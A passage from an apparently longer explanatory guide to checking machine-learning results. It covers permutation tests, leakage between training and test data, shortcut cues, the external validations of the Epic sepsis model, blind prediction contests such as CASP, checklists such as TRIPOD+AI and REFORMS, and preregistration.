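where "at least as well" means as well as the run with the real labels. A small p-value, usually below 0.05, is evidence that the measurements and the labels are related, as *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) explains.

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real run. If the measurements and labels are unrelated, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and their score is equally likely to take any rank. When none of 999 shuffled runs matches or beats the real score, p is 1/1,000, or 0.001. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) leaves out both 1s, which would make p zero here. A p-value of zero would mean that chance could never produce the score, which no number of shuffles can prove.

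Very small groups can't produce a small p-value. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) points out that p cannot fall below 1 divided by the number of different ways to arrange the labels. With six people, three of them ill, there are 20 arrangements, so the minimum p is 0.05. With eight people, four of them ill, there are 70 arrangements, and the minimum is about 0.014.

The researcher also has to shuffle the labels first and then repeat every later step. Suppose a team picked its features using all the data, including the test cases. If the team keeps those features and shuffles the labels only for the final training, the shuffled scores will be close to chance and the leak will stay hidden. If it picks the features again after each shuffle, the leak will push the shuffled scores above chance, and the team will notice the problem.

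### Shuffling by person or recording

When each person supplies many cases, a permutation test can mislead if it gives one person's cases different labels. Suppose a model has to detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and recordings of the same person are in both the training and test sets. If the researcher shuffles the labels recording by recording, each person ends up with a mixture of labels. Recognising a voice then no longer helps to predict the label, so the shuffled scores drop to the level of guessing. The real score gets a tiny p-value, even though the model may have learned only to recognise voices.

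If the researcher shuffles the labels by person, all of one person's recordings get the same label, whether or not it is correct. The model can't learn anything about the disease from these labels, but it can still recognise a voice and repeat the label that went with it in training. A score well above chance on shuffled labels therefore reveals the leak between training and test data and shows how large it is. When EEG researchers cut recordings into segments, they must likewise give all segments of a recording the same shuffled label.

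In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffled the diagnosis labels by person in smartphone data from a Parkinson's study. The data were at least 100 voice recordings from each of 22 people, half of whom had the disease. Over 1,000 shuffles, the AUCs centred on 0.95. The AUC with the real labels fell in the middle of the shuffled ones (p about 0.5), so the model's nearly perfect performance was little or no sign that it had learned anything about Parkinson's.

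In a test of finger tapping, also with 22 people, the real score was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, so that model had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. The shuffled scores fell when the data included more people, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

This fault is common. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review of 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis, 28 of which split the measurements without regard to which person they came from. Some researchers defend that split, arguing that if a small, varied group is divided by person, the training data may lack some forms of the disease and the model will look worse than it is. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own data, but it can't explain an AUC of 0.95 with meaningless labels. They recommend recruiting more people.

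*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes a more direct check. The team trained a classifier to identify which participant had made a movement, and it was right every time. A classifier that can do this could label each child correctly without learning what distinguishes children with autism.

### Why shuffling misses shortcuts

At the hospital whose newer scanner marks its images, suppose 95 of 100 patients on the newer scanner are ill, and 5 of 100 on the older one. A model that uses only the mark is then 95% accurate. After an ordinary shuffle of the labels, about half the patients on each scanner are labelled "ill", so accuracy falls to about 50%, and 999 shuffles give a p-value of 0.001. The test correctly detects a link between the images and the labels, but that link comes from the scanner's mark. Wu and Zhang mistakenly took a similar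 drop in accuracy as evidence about criminals' faces.

A different shuffle can expose a shortcut that somebody already suspects. If the researcher shuffles labels only among patients scanned on the same machine, 95 of the 100 on the newer scanner will still have the label "ill". The model that uses the mark will score 95% after every shuffle, so p will be 1, and the researcher will know that the score is no evidence that the model detects anything except the scanner. Chaibub Neto and colleagues earlier developed a separate shuffling test for the influence of age, gender and similar characteristics.

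Shuffling labels within each collection of images fails as a check when the cue and the label coincide completely. In the COVID-19 studies that took positive and negative images from separate collections, every image in a collection had the same label, so shuffling would change nothing. Researchers then have to alter the images, for example by removing the lungs, or test whether the model can predict something the images can't reveal, such as whether the person whose knee is shown drinks beer. These controls work well, but only for cues that researchers have already thought of.

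### The Epic sepsis model

External validation can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, because a cue that works in one hospital may not work in another. The best-documented example concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and kills many hospital patients. Doctors want to treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients, released a model that regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

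In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied data to build it. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. He objected to this definition, though not to Epic's calculation, because a model built on it predicts what doctors have already noticed, and hospitals need warning of the cases doctors have missed.

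In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the same model three times, changing only which of its predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient went home | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
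| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so an alert in the last row gave a doctor no information. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Part of the drop may also have come from having less data so early in a stay.

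The first row shows that testing a model on data from an outside hospital is not enough. The AUC of 0.87 is higher than any Epic reported, because the leak through doctors' orders exists in every hospital. The researchers who did the external validation found the fault only because they asked when a prediction would be useful.

Later tests gave similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled results for the sepsis model from 11 sites and got an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Two other Epic models, which predict readmission and death, also fell short of the company's figures. But Epic's model for predicting patient deterioration nearly matched the company's own result, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.80.

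### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. The company also changed its definition of sepsis to match the international one, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Hospitals can retrain the new model on data from their own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed Epic's updated sepsis model through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new model was clearly better, but at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new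 version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

These scores also depend on how researchers calculate them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested a version that had not been retrained locally, using 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They first gave each patient a single score, as most studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest prediction in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86. But half the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

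Tuttle and colleagues then checked, hour by hour, whether the latest predictions identified the patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.62, and false alerts per correct alert rose from six to 24. They don't consider either method right for every purpose. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

A sepsis model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, compared the new model's predictions with three official definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. They ran the model silently, so no doctor saw its output. This precaution is useful because one common definition requires that a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture, so an alert that prompts those orders could make its own prediction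 come true. Under that definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before doctors ordered a blood test they often use when they suspect sepsis.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, wants regulators to require external validation on new patients before they authorise any diagnostic AI. The Epic case supports this, but the article also shows how easily people misread results. It says the first model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but that number is the AUC. The model flagged 79% of sepsis patients.

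### Predicting what nobody has published

In an external validation, the answers usually exist before the test, and someone who has them can adjust the model or the scoring until the result looks good. In blind prediction, researchers commit to their predictions before they can know the answers. The best-known example is CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that has taken place every two years since 1994.

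A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The CASP organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have determined, or soon will, but have not made public. The contestants receive only the order of the amino acids and submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then lay each prediction over the shape found in the laboratory. The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true position. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) If these percentages are 60, 80, 96 and 100, the score is 84.

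In 2020 AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considers a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result. *Science* reported that the organisers had wondered whether DeepMind was cheating. One of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, therefore gave AlphaFold a protein whose shape his own laboratory had failed to work out in ten years. Nobody knew the shape, so a leaked answer could not explain a correct prediction. AlphaFold's prediction fitted the laboratory's X-ray data so well that his team solved the structure within half an hour.

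Blind prediction deals with several faults at once. The test cases can't have been in the training data, nobody can pick the best of many models by its test score, and every competing model is tested on the same proteins. It gives less support to conclusions that go beyond the test, because the contest includes only proteins that laboratories manage to study, and a correct shape doesn't establish what a protein does or how a mutation would affect it. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend contests with secret test data and impartial organisers, but warn that fields which adopt them can end up pursuing one accuracy measure and neglecting everything else.

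The same approach can also give people good reason to believe a disappointing result. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge kept some of the children's outcomes secret while 160 teams tried to predict them from thousands of facts about each family. The best models accounted for about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a regression on four variables. A single team with all the data could have kept adjusting its model until the results looked more impressive.

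Many questions don't allow such a test. A political scientist, for example, may wait decades for enough new civil wars.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stricter check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it.

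Mathematicians can accept proofs from AI systems without trusting the systems. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The proof is in a form that a computer can check, so nobody has to judge whether the agents are reliable. If a biologist receives 464 predictions about enzymes, no program can confirm them from axioms, so someone has to check them in the laboratory or against the literature.

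A reader still has to check what the theorem states. OpenAI's proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved the case without an outside force, as Terence Tao described on his blog. A proof checker would accept both proofs, but it can't detect a headline that confuses them. With a classifier, the reader has to check whether the labels mean what the paper's title suggests, and has to question the data as well.

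### Checklists and how well researchers follow them

Several checklists aim to get researchers to describe the details on which a score depends.

| Checklist | Purpose | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model info sheets (21 questions) | Authors argue that their result has no leakage | Did the test data stay out of every step? Is each feature one the model could properly have? Do the test cases represent the population in the claim? |
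| REFORMS (32 questions) | Authors in any science report their study | What is the claim, and about whom? Where do the data come from? Can others rerun the analysis? How uncertain is the score, and how far does it generalise? |
| TRIPOD+AI (27 items) | Authors report a clinical prediction model | Who were the patients? How did the team define the outcome, handle missing data, and build and test the model? |
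| PROBAST+AI (34 questions) | Readers judge a clinical prediction model | Are the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis sound, and do they suit the intended use? |

Kapoor and Narayanan tried their info sheets on the four faulty papers about civil war and concluded that the sheets would have revealed every leak. This was an easy test because they already knew where the leaks were. REFORMS also covers wrong conclusions that researchers draw from a correct score. AI Snake Oil gives the example of a paper that calls a model fit for clinical use when nobody has tried it outside the conditions of the original test.

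Compliance is poor where researchers have measured it. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues examined 152 medical papers from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to build prediction models. The median paper reported 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI. Fewer than 4% of the papers properly described how many patients entered the study and how many dropped out at each stage. The team also assessed the same papers with the original PROBAST and rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias.

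Publishing a checklist may not change much by itself. In 2020 Amir Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues compared 32 papers published before TRIPOD with 38 published after it. The earlier papers reported 74% of the items and the later ones 76%, a difference that chance could easily explain. These percentages are higher than Andaur Navarro's because the two teams chose different papers and counted differently. REFORMS and the info sheets seem to have no comparable figures yet.

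A completed checklist could also lend a result unearned authority. TRIPOD+AI is a standard for reporting, so a paper can comply with an item by clearly describing a flawed method. A reader who sees only "reported according to TRIPOD+AI" may assume that the methods were good. Authors can also give wrong answers in good faith. Someone who has never heard of leakage through imputation will write that the training and test data were separate. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that wrong answers might give reviewers "false assurances", and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

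Supporters of checklists argue that a precise false statement is easier to challenge than a vague one. This is a good argument if somebody does challenge the statements. A checklist saying that the team behind the 2016 civil war paper had filled in over 95% of the values in its test set would have alerted many readers. But if an editor only confirms that every question has an answer, the checklist can make the paper look more trustworthy without anyone having tested its claims. No experiment seems to have measured whether readers trust a paper more because it includes a checklist.

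### Shared code and plans made in advance

Shared data let critics find the errors in the cancer and civil war papers, but sharing code doesn't guarantee that it works. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, cites a study in which researchers could reproduce the results of only 26% of a sample of articles in *Science*. Code that runs can also reproduce the original mistake, so somebody has to read it.

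Samsonau built a tool that checks scientific code for 66 kinds of error. On hand-checked Kaggle analyses, it found every leak caused by preparing the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and 65% of its warnings about such leaks were right. It missed every leak in which the same cases appeared in both sets. On code from published papers, only five of its 21 most serious warnings were right, according to the AI model used to check them. As with AI reviewers, a person has to confirm what the tool reports.

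In preregistration, researchers publish their plan before they see the results. For a classifier, the plan would name the data, the label, the split, the baseline and the measure of success. This makes it harder to try 20 models and report the best, or to change the claim to suit the score. Most of the evidence that preregistration matters comes from research without machine learning. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became a requirement, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed in those years, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

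Preregistration is easier to get around when the data already exist, because a researcher can download a public dataset, explore it, and only then register a plan. Secret test data prevent this because the researcher can't explore them first.

### Which check catches which fault

The entries below assume that the researchers carry out each check properly.

| Check | False data | Leakage | Shortcuts | Weak baselines | Unjustified inference |
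|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling labels by whole person or recording | No | Often | No | No | No |
| Controls aimed at a suspected cue | No | Sometimes | Yes, for that cue | No | Partly |
| External validation | If the second dataset is independent | Often, but not if the leak exists everywhere | If the cue differs in the new place | If a strong baseline faces the same cases | Only for the population tested |
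| Blind prediction | Yes | Yes | If the cue changes in the new cases | If strong rivals take part | Only for the kind of case tested |
| Checklists | Reveal missing provenance | If authors know what to look for | Seldom | Reveal which baseline the team used | Make the claim explicit |
| Shared code and data | Reveal contradictions within a file | If someone reads the code | If someone tests for them | Let others try a stronger one | No |
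| Preregistration | No | Limits choosing by test score | No | If the plan names a strong one | Limits changing the claim afterwards |
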